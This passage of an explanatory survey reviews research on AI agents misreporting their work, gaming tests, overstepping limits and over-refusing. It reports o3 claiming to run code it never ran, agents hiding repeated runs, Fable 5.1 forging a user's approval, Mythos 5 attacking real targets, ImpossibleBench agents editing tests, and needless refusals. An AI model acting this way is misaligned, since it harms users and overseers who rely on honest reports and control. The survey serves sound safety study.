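| A second file sets it to 10 MB | File saved | "Done" | 10 MB |

Suppose the user was 90% confident beforehand that the change would work. Bayes' rule gives the effect of reading the report:

odds of success after = odds before × P("Done" | success) / P("Done" | failure).

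The agent writes "Done" in both rows, so the fraction is 1 and the user should still be 90% confident. A longer or more emphatic report would not help, because the agent writes it from its history h, which is the same in both rows. Self-critique has the same limit.

Suppose an agent saves a new upload limit to a file but doesn't test an upload. The user can still learn from its report about things the agent did observe. If the file had failed to save, the agent would have seen an error and might have mentioned it. "I saved the new limit but haven't tested an upload" is no better evidence than "Done" about whether the limit works, but the user can see from it what to check.

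### Describing code that never ran

An agent can misreport even its own actions. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Transluce had given the model no tool for running code, but the model claimed to have run Python programs, and in some conversations it said it had run them on a laptop outside the chat. When users questioned these claims, it often defended them by making up more.

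Transluce's researchers found the first cases by talking to the model. They then had another language model try to draw out more such claims in many further conversations, and used software to search the transcripts. OpenAI's reasoning models made these claims more often than its GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models did. Because the conversations were designed to elicit fabrications, they can't show how often ordinary users encountered them.

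Transluce proposed several causes. Training that rewards correct answers gives a model little reward for admitting that it can't do something. A model that had a code tool for much of its training may also describe using one when it is absent. And o3 did not keep its reasoning from earlier turns, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, it had no record to consult and produced a plausible story instead.

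It is harder to say whether o3 was lying. In a related study, Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini some code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They note that when a model without visible reasoning claims to have done something it can't do, the cause could be hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception. They found what they consider intentional deception in o3-mini's reasoning. They suggest it could result from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, though they also list other hypotheses.

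Intent is a less natural explanation for false details that gain the model nothing. o3 also reported spending an afternoon or a weekend on jobs that took it seconds. A person would often need that long for the same job, so the model may have been imitating how people write about their work.

Newer models make things up much less often when a tool is missing. *Honesty & Hallucinations* is a set of notes on the system card, or published testing report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It includes results for prompts that call for a capability the model doesn't have. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The older models often wrote out a tool call and its result as if they had used a real shell or database. Mythos Preview instead explained that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

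### 160 runs and no reported failures

An agent with working tools can still report that it completed a task when it did not. In September 2026 a developer working alone published a small experiment on agents that operate a web browser. The four tasks were logging in, reaching a target number of page elements, operating a page's dynamic controls, and deleting items until one was left. Two open models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, attempted each task 20 times.

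After each run, a program checked the state of the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and never shown to the agent. The table counts the runs in which the agent reported success but the page failed the check.

| Task | Mistral Small, of 20 | gpt-oss-120b, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Reach a target number of elements | 18 | 20 |
| Operate dynamic controls | 20 | 19 |
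| Delete until one is left | 12 | 2 |

In total, 91 of the 160 runs ended with a false report of success. Another five, all Mistral's on the deletion task, reached the step limit without a conclusion. No agent ever reported failure, and of the 155 claims of success, 64 (41%) were true. Knowing only which task an agent had attempted would have predicted the outcome far better than reading its report.

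At least one model could report failure. In a separate condition, the developer ended the login session halfway through by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. The login page came back, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. The developer's explanation is that agents report plainly visible failures and miss subtle ones. This is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between different tasks. Mistral never failed the login task in the undisturbed runs, so all its false reports came from the other three tasks, which may be harder to report on for reasons besides visibility. For instance, an agent that has lost count may report success because its count is wrong.

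Agents also misread pages that they did look at. In earlier runs of the login task, Llama 3.3 70B logged in and correctly noted that a "Logout" link showed it had succeeded. It then clicked the link, which logged it out, and reported "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." This inference was wrong because the page showed that the agent was no longer logged in. Llama failed in this way or a similar one in 34 of 89 runs. The failure rate ranged from 10% to 60% across sessions with essentially the same set-up, so a single session of ten runs would have been a poor guide to the overall rate.

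This is one author's study, and nobody else has checked the harness. The developer found five measurement errors in it during the study. The models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. The false-report rates shouldn't be applied to other agents, but the experiment shows how completely a set of reports can fail to separate successes from failures.

### Leaving out what the agent saw

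More checking would not help if the agent already has the facts and leaves them out of its report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which this happened. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new way of training language models. It compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

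Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but 15% once Epoch AI accounted for its slower training and counted only the part that followed the rules.

When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which increases the odds of getting a good score by chance. Suppose a useless method's scores are normally distributed across runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's average. An agent that reports only that run is reporting a real measurement, but the apparent improvement is due to chance.

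The agents' reasoning showed that they knew repeating runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol did not mention them in its write-up. Both agents also described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on.

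Owen and Bye don't consider the write-ups directly untrue, and they leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. The cause matters less than the missing facts to someone deciding whether to use the method. A reader might check a write-up for false sentences, find none, and still believe that the method worked.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside test of Fable 5.2 in which some of the model's reports contradicted its work. The tasks tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. An automatic grader marked some solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them looked so honest that peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the descriptions gave slightly different numbers than the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The work took a couple of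 days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a false report can lead a person to distrust a correct check.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a classifier that compared agents' final reports with the records of their training sessions and flagged only clear contradictions. On the same set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of sessions for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. At Mythos 5.1's rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would get about 18 clearly false reports a day.

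Another test gives Sonnet 4.6 a much higher rate than the classifier's 0.46%. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog's reading of the system card for the earlier Fable 5, reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. That test was presumably built to provoke dishonesty, whereas the classifier screened training tasks of all sorts and ignored doubtful cases. Both measures suggest that newer models have improved, but neither gives the rate to expect in ordinary use.

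Anthropic's classifier would also flag nothing in the upload example. The agent saved the file and reported that it was done, and this report matches the record in both rows. A model could have a contradiction rate of zero and still give false reports about effects it never observed.

Omissions seem harder to reduce than false claims. In about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models did, but scored about the same as them on leaving out facts the user would clearly want to know.

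### Evidence from outside the agent

In the browser experiment, reading the state of the page exposed all 91 false reports. Someone can check the upload limit in the same way, by uploading a 20-megabyte file to see whether the server accepts it. It helps if someone other than the agent writes the success condition before the agent starts, since an agent's own tests can repeat its misunderstanding of the request.

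Reading one piece of system state isn't enough to confirm a research result. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

Logs can show what an agent did. A log of o3's conversations would have contained no tool calls, so a reader could have immediately dismissed its claims that it had run Python. A log of training runs shows how many times an agent repeated an experiment before reporting its best score. The harness has to attach the log, because if the model copies the output into its report, the reader is relying on the model again, and older models have invented tool results.

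The same applies to a user's permission. In Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 once needed a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and it passed the check by supplying a quotation the user had never written. A harness that searched the conversation for the quoted words would have rejected the quotation. Anthropic's monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions of this general sort in less than 0.01% of the outputs it screened.

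Few people will read a log of several hundred calls. A second model can compare the log with the agent's report, as Anthropic's classifier does, and flag only the contradictions. But the log of the upload job is identical in both rows of the example, so neither a person nor a model could tell from it whether the limit had changed.

Developers can also train agents to report more accurately. Across all of Anthropic's training tasks, the rate of clearly false reports fell from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Fable 5. But each model trained on a different mix of tasks, so these figures don't show how much of the drop came from better reporting habits or which change in training caused it.

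A simple scoring rule shows what such training has to reward. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a true claim of success, v points for saying that it has not verified the result, and loses c points for a false claim. If it believes that the work succeeded with probability p, it does better to claim success when

p > (v + c) / (1 + c).

If v and c are both zero, the agent does best to claim success even when success is very unlikely. With v = 0.5 and c = 1, it should claim success only if it is more than 75% sure. An agent that is 90% sure about the upload limit would still write "Done". Raising c to 9 moves the threshold to 95%, so the same agent does better to test an upload or admit that it hasn't, if its confidence is accurate.

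To teach an agent to be careful about effects it has not observed, the grader also has to check the resulting state. If the grader compares reports only with logs, it will reward "Done" equally in both rows of the example.

Good behaviour in training or testing may also fail to carry over to ordinary work. On one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The experiment measured shortcuts, not reports. But if reporting also depends on whether a model believes it is being tested, developers will underestimate how often it misreports in ordinary use.

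## Agents that could state the harm and acted anyway

In atomic chess, every capture sets off an explosion that removes the captured piece, the piece that took it and any adjacent pieces except pawns. The game uses the same board, pieces and notation as ordinary chess, but a familiar move can have a very different effect. Taking an undefended pawn with a queen wins a pawn in ordinary chess, but in atomic chess it also destroys the queen.

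*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) tests whether agents follow a stated rule when it conflicts with what they learned in training. Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which the best move in ordinary chess is a severe blunder in atomic chess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 chose moves in the same positions under each set of rules, and the prompt stated the atomic rule in full. The average drop in the player's estimated chance of winning after a move was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary rules.

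These are errors of inference, because the rule and the position determine the result of every move. Some may be miscalculations. But Co and Konuganti also read the models' reasoning and found cases where a model worked out that a move was bad under the atomic rule, then played it anyway. They call this *unpropagated refutation*. The ratios of 2.1 to 4.6 cover every kind of mistake, so they don't measure how common this one is.

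A companion paper, *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, reports that more reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. Performance collapsed when the prompt left out the atomic rule, so the models were using the rule, though not reliably. The gap was visible only when Co and Konuganti selected positions where the two sets of rules conflict, so it describes play in those positions rather than typical play.

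*Agent Plasticity* (2026), which studies agents that keep notes and write code to improve at tasks such as ordinary chess, describes a similar failure whose cause is easier to see. GPT-5.5's notes and code checks forbade an early capture of a certain pawn if the opponent could take the capturing knight back. But the agent also had an opening book, a fixed list of prepared moves, and it played moves from the book without running the checks, so adding more rules could not help. Long after the first of these rules appeared, the agent still played the capture from the book in a test game. The move worsened its position by the equivalent of about 2.6 pawns, and it lost the game.

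### When better information is not enough

An agent may cause harm because it doesn't know what its action will do, because it thinks the target isn't real, or because its judgement of the harm has too little influence on its choice. A simple model separates these failures. Suppose an agent goes ahead when

B > w × p × H,

where B is the value it places on finishing the task, H is the harm it expects if the target is real, p is the probability it gives to the target being real, and w is the weight that this harm carries in its choice. Language models presumably don't calculate anything so tidy. But the product shows why a sensible remedy can fail: if one factor is close to zero, increasing another may not be enough.

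Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, with B = 10 and H = 1,000. If it gives the harm full weight (w = 1) but thinks there is only a 0.5% chance that the database is real, the right-hand side is 5 and it goes ahead. Convincing it that the database is probably real would stop it. If w is 0.005, it goes ahead even when it is certain that the database is real.

In most of the accidents described earlier, H was too low. The Gemini CLI agent expected no harm from moving files, and listing the new folder would have corrected that expectation. The same check doesn't help when an agent has already recognised the harm and carries on.

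### Requests that an agent should have questioned

A *computer-use agent* operates a desktop computer with mouse clicks, keystrokes and commands. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) introduces BLIND-ACT, a benchmark that measures how often such agents pursue a goal they should question. Its 90 tasks run in a virtual machine, and each contains a problem.

In 30 tasks, the problem is in the context. For example, a user asks the agent to share meeting notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes. Another 30 leave something unclear, such as which of two scripts tidies a folder and which deletes every file. The last 30 are contradictory or impossible, such as switching off the firewall to make a computer more secure.

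A language model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had pursued the goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context. It found that agents had done so in 80.8% of tasks, averaged over the nine models tested. The agents fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3% of tasks. Some of the difference reflects a lack of skill. Llama-3.2-11B pursued the goal this way in 88.8% of tasks but completed the action in 17.7%.

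Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. The judging model also erred slightly towards finding fault. On 48 attempts that people had labelled, about one in eleven of its findings of fault was wrong.

Two additions to the prompt reduced the problem. The first told the agent to consider safety, privacy, feasibility and similar matters instead of pursuing the goal blindly. The second also told it to pause and reflect before each step.

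| Model | Pursued the goal regardless | With the first addition | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 52.1% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 44.4% | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Average of nine | 80.8% | 65.2% | 61.4% |

Neither addition contained any facts about the task, so Claude Opus 4 could have noticed many of these problems from the start but lacked a reason to look for them. Although its behavior improved, a warning of this kind could also make an agent hesitate over harmless requests. BLIND-ACT can't measure that, because an agent that refused every task would get a perfect score. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

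With the additions, some agents described the harm more clearly and caused it anyway. In one task, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets every account on the computer read and change them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that 777 was insecure and that 700, which restricts access to the owner, would be safer. It explained what to do "if you still want to proceed" but typed the 777 command in the same step, before the user could answer. The agent was following an explicit instruction, but it had already recognized that the user might not want to proceed, and it needed to ask first.

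When a user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk, Claude Sonnet 4 called the request unsafe and unrealistic, then decided to go ahead because the user had requested it. *SafeAgent* (2025) gives examples of models that took unsafe actions as agents but could recognise the risk when asked to evaluate the same actions.

### Alarming words and harmful results

*Read the Scene, Not the Script* measures both needless refusals and harmful compliance, although it uses chat requests instead of tasks on a computer. Its benchmark has 150 groups of four requests. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds either alarming or innocent with a question whose answer is either harmless or could cause harm. Two requests in each group are mismatched, with one pairing a harmful question with an innocent background and the other pairing a harmless question with an alarming background.

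A model that judges requests by their wording will tend to answer harmful ones that sound harmless and refuse harmless ones that sound harmful. The paper's simplest example of a mistaken refusal is a model declining to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

All 12 models tested gave some harmful answers and refused some harmless requests, and those that made fewer of one error usually made more of the other. Llama-3-8B's rates were 17.9% for harmful answers and 64.6% for needless refusals, while a version of another 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had rates of 83.8% and 8.7%. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Qwen3-30B's reasoning version gave slightly fewer harmful answers than its ordinary version (18.1% against 20.3%) but refused far more harmless requests (57.5% against 38.2%).

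The paper then tests a remedy, which is to train models on 4,000 examples that reason about the consequences of answering. It compares these models with copies trained on ordinary safety reasoning about the same prompts, or on the answers alone.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: needless refusals | Mistral-7B: harmful answers | Mistral-7B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
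| None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 70.1% | 17.3% |
| Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 8.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 16.7% | 53.2% | 20.0% | 51.3% |

Training the models to reason about consequences cut harmful answers by more than two thirds, but it doubled Qwen's needless refusals and tripled Mistral's, so much of the effect was to make the models refuse more. Compared with ordinary safety reasoning, it lowered both error rates for both models, but only by 2 to 5 points. On XSTest, a separate set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, the same training raised the share that Qwen answered from 65.6% to 70.6% and lowered Mistral's from 70.7% to 67.9%.

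Qwen internally represented whether a request's outcome was harmful, but its answers did not consistently reflect this. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, only on requests where wording and outcome matched. They then tested it on requests where the two did not match. Using activity from the model's middle layers, the probe classified these requests as harmful or harmless almost perfectly.

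### From judgement to action

A probe shows what information a model contains, but not whether that information affects what the model does. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by changing the internal activity of three open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, and observing the results. In each scenario, a tool call would work but a stated policy prohibited it, for instance because the recipient of some data wasn't authorized to see it. The model was asked either to judge the call by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, or to choose its next action from a list.

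In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly answered BLOCK in one format but preferred the prohibited call in the other. Mistral Small did the same in 35 scenarios and Gemma 3 in all 60.

Chen and colleagues then looked for directions in the models' internal activity that controlled the judgement and the choice of action. Pushing a model along the judgement direction made it much more likely to answer BLOCK, but affected its choice of action only 1.0–3.6% as much as an equal push along the action direction. Part of this gap is to be expected, because they had derived the action direction from the actions themselves. A stricter comparison placed the judgement and the action in one continuous text. Pushing the model towards BLOCK during the judgement then had no detectable effect on the later action beyond that of a random push.

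Putting a written BLOCK verdict in the prompt worked better, shifting all three models strongly away from the prohibited call. An agent might therefore act more safely if it has to write down a verdict before choosing an action. This isn't guaranteed, because the o4-mini agent wrote its objection immediately above the command it issued. A stricter harness can refuse to run any command that a separate judge has blocked, as Caper does.

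The experiment measured which action each model assigned the higher probability, not what it did in a long task, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones. It still shows that improving a model's judgement and improving its behaviour can require separate work.

### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately enabled and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported no real-world harm.

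Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI was still unsure in August whether the model knew its targets were real. The model's reasoning was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it concluding that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", yet the model apparently decided that the developers it found there were part of the evaluation.

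AISI replayed the situation in simulations to investigate it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies showed similar patterns, though less prominently.

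Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the belief had a better basis. The people running the tests told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Claude therefore started with false information about p from the testers, whereas Mythos 5 apparently reached its false belief without being told anything false.

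Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The disagreement matters because an agent that recognises a test may show less restraint, since nobody gets hurt if the targets are simulated, or more, since its conduct is being assessed. The first effect may have been stronger in Mythos 5 and the second in its successors. In that case, the newer models would attack real targets more often than their test results suggest. This is a realistic concern because Fable 5.2 showed restraint in peralice's experiment when the prompt mentioned a benchmark.

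A September 2026 entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Belief, pressure or weak control

The most charitable explanation of Mythos 5's conduct is that it sincerely but wrongly believed its targets were simulated. If so, information that raised its estimate of the probability that they were real should have reduced the attacks, but in the replays it did not. The model's answers about harm to real people also count against this explanation.

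However, the replays were simulations, so the statement that the target was a real person was false, and the model may not have believed it. The model's answer to a separate question may also differ from what it assumes while working on a task. The replays therefore weaken the explanation that the model acted on a mistaken belief, but they can't rule it out.

The decision to attack could also have produced the belief. A model that is already pursuing a plan may generate reasons why the plan is acceptable, which would explain why the reasons were so poor and why contradicting them had no effect.

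Pressure to finish the task (a high B) fits much of the evidence from BLIND-ACT. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the user's request as its reason for continuing, and training that rewards finished tasks could plausibly strengthen this tendency. But this pressure can't explain why a model plays a chess move that it has just shown to be bad, because the move makes it less likely to win. This is true whether or not the opponent is real. Atomic chess is therefore the clearest case of a model's judgement not affecting its action, although the evidence consists of examples. Chen and colleagues' interventions provide measurements that support the same explanation, but on smaller models.

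In the Mythos 5 replays, either strong pressure or weak control could leave the attack rate unchanged when the model learned more about its target, so the replays cannot distinguish between the two. A further replay could vary the pressure instead, for example by letting the model end the challenge without penalty if it reported that it had found no permitted solution. A large fall in attacks would suggest that pressure was driving them, while little change would make weak control the more likely explanation.

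Anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning may accept a plausible excuse, such as "These people are simulated", without checking it. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A monitor with access to the network records could check the claim directly by looking at whether a connection leaves the test environment. The people running a test can also prevent such connections, and Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

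## Training on results, and withholding them on purpose

An agent that reads a failed test can use the result for the rest of its session, but reading it doesn't change the underlying model. Developers can also turn results into a *reward*, a score that *reinforcement learning* uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring actions become more likely. They can do this whether or not the agent sees the results.

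| Kind of training | Model sees results while working | Later results affect the training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text that people have already written | No | No |
| Rewarding a single program if it passes tests | No | Yes |
| Rewarding a program written over several attempts, with test results in between | Yes | Yes |
| Rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement of it | Yes | No |

Some safety researchers prefer the last combination, because a model that profits from good results also profits from distorting the way developers measure them.

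### Learning to use test results

Models that haven't been trained on execution feedback often make poor use of a failed test. In 2024 Meta's *RLEF* (reinforcement learning from execution feedback) trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, it saw which of a few public tests had failed and how. Once a program passed them, or the attempts ran out, the harness ran private tests that the model never saw. The reward was 1 if the program passed all the tests and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for any reply without valid code. Keeping some tests private stops the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from an error message.

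In one session, the trained 70-billion-parameter model had to find the largest remainder from dividing two numbers in a given range. Its first program printed 13 where the answer was 12. Its second tried every divisor and ran out of time on a range of almost a billion numbers. The third used a formula and passed.

The next table compares three independent attempts with one attempt and up to two repairs.

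| Model | Independent attempts, before training | Repair, before training | Independent attempts, after training | Repair, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.8% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26.2% | 27.4% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the models often resubmitted the same program despite the error message, which is a form of anchoring. After training, they made larger changes, and repairing a failed program worked clearly better than starting over.

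To test whether larger changes alone explained this gain, the researchers replaced the real test results with failures from a program for an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer programs, which means they had been using the content of the messages. But the chance that at least one of ten sessions succeeded fell only slightly, apparently because the models resorted to trying a variety of programs.

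Training also helped without practice at repair. A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on single programs solved 32.9% of the problems when later allowed to repair its programs, so this simpler training accounts for over two fifths of the full gain. The smaller model barely improved when trained without test results, reaching 10.9%, compared with 16.0% when they were included. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the results, because the model trained without them always had to make three attempts and could replace a correct program with a wrong one.

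The experiment used 2024 models, but it shows that models' weak use of feedback is partly due to how they are trained. Some more recent work, such as ReflexiCoder, instead trains models to work without test results.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Tests are only a proxy for what the user wants. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject. If honest work passes the tests with probability p and a trick passes with probability q, a reward for passing favours the trick when q > p. Reward hacking differs from an honest mistake, in which an agent writes a faulty test and believes the program that passes it is right.

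Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how readily agents cheat. They altered tests from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that a correct solution would fail. In one problem, the correct count of certain integers between 10 and 20 is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In another version of the benchmark, two tests require different answers to the same question. The prompt told agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

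GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when each task had one altered answer. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. On short competition problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test's exact input, or counted how often the test had called a function and gave a different answer the second time. GPT-5 once created an error code that compared as equal to any text, which let it pass two tests that expected different codes.

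These rates come from 2025 models given impossible tasks, and an agent that can pass honestly has less reason to cheat. But newer models still take forbidden shortcuts, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment.

An agent may also pass a faulty test without meaning to deceive anyone. Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to make Django, a web framework, stop using an outdated setting. It instead gave that setting priority, as the faulty test required, and described this as backward compatibility. It may have misunderstood the task. A second model checking the session accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86–89% of the passes on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the larger software tasks.

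Letting agents resubmit after seeing failed tests led to more honest repair and more gaming. Averaged over the models, success on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the share of contradictory tasks that agents passed rose from 33% to 38%.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming but made agents worse at the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but didn't prevent the other tricks. Stricter wording in the prompt cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1% on short contradictory problems, but a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54% on the larger tasks.

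Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Pressure to pass therefore seems to explain much of the gaming by OpenAI's models. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tested finished models, but a developer who rewarded passes gained by gaming during training would make gaming more common.

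### When the training data cannot react

Some alignment researchers see consequence-blindness as a goal. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) applies the term to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict existing text. Suppose a model would find stories easier to predict if every sentence repeated the one before. Predicting repetition would make its predictions wrong without making the stories in the training data repetitive.

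Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and D for the collection of training text. Pretraining reduces the average prediction error

L(θ) = average of error(θ, x) over texts x in D.

Since D does not depend on θ, the only way to lower the error is to predict better.

A model trained like this can still look far ahead. Working out how the opponent will reply several moves later helps it predict a strong player's next chess move. Training also adjusts how the model processes early words so that it can predict later ones more accurately, but doesn't reward it for changing what those later words will be.

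Pretraining is attractive for safety because it gives the model no reason to gather resources, resist being switched off, or behave well now in order to misbehave later, all of which are useful only through their effects. But janus does not claim that this makes the model harmless. A model that accurately predicts power-hungry people will write the actions they would take, and the harness may carry them out. A model could also acquire goals that its training did not call for.

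The argument fails once the training text depends on the model, as when developers train a model on its own output or collect web pages that earlier versions helped to write. D then becomes D(θ), and the error can fall either because the model predicts better or because the text has become easier to predict. Reinforcement learning on results goes further, because it is designed to reward actions for what they lead to.

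### A test for hidden incentives

A learner may have an incentive to change its own future inputs and still not learn to do so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive *hidden*. Their example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what its readers like, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

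Their main test is a game in which a learner cooperates or defects at each turn, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last turn | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last turn | 0.5 | 0 |

In a test by Krueger and colleagues, cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next turn. They set the learner to count only its present reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it fails the test, because it is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

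A simple reinforcement learning algorithm passed the test, but it often failed when combined with *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward table stayed the same, and each learner still counted only its present reward. But learners that had cooperated earlier were now collecting the benefits, so they were the ones copied.

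Another common algorithm, Q-learning, failed in three of five runs without any such selection, and cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It estimates the average reward that follows each action, and it tends to repeat its actions. Suppose each action follows the same action a fraction ρ of the time. From the table, the average reward is then 0.5 − ρ for defecting and ρ − 1 for cooperating. Cooperating therefore has the higher average when ρ is above 0.75, even though defecting always gives more reward on the present turn. The learner comes to favor cooperating without planning ahead, because it credits its present action with the benefits of the previous one.

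Krueger and colleagues also tried *context swapping*, which repeatedly moves learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. This nearly always worked in the small tests but not in their simulated news service. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made it change readers' interests faster.

The learners were tiny, so we can't infer from these failures how likely a language model is to fail. But the failures show that training a learner only on immediate rewards may not be enough to make it ignore the future. A developer who trained several agents this way and kept the one with the best results after a month could bring the long-term incentive back.

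### Rewarding a step before its outcome is known

MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, is meant to keep an agent useful over many steps without rewarding it for where those steps lead. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from how ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its immediate reward and every later one:

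rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T.

MONA gives it credit only for

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

The target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which one action sets up an undeserved reward for a later one. In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but it was not told to check whether they covered the problem well. The program's score was the share of tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. Both training methods used the same scores, but ordinary training also credited the test-writing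 step with the program's score.

A calculation with invented scores shows why this matters. In the experiment, the test score counted for a tenth as much as the program score.

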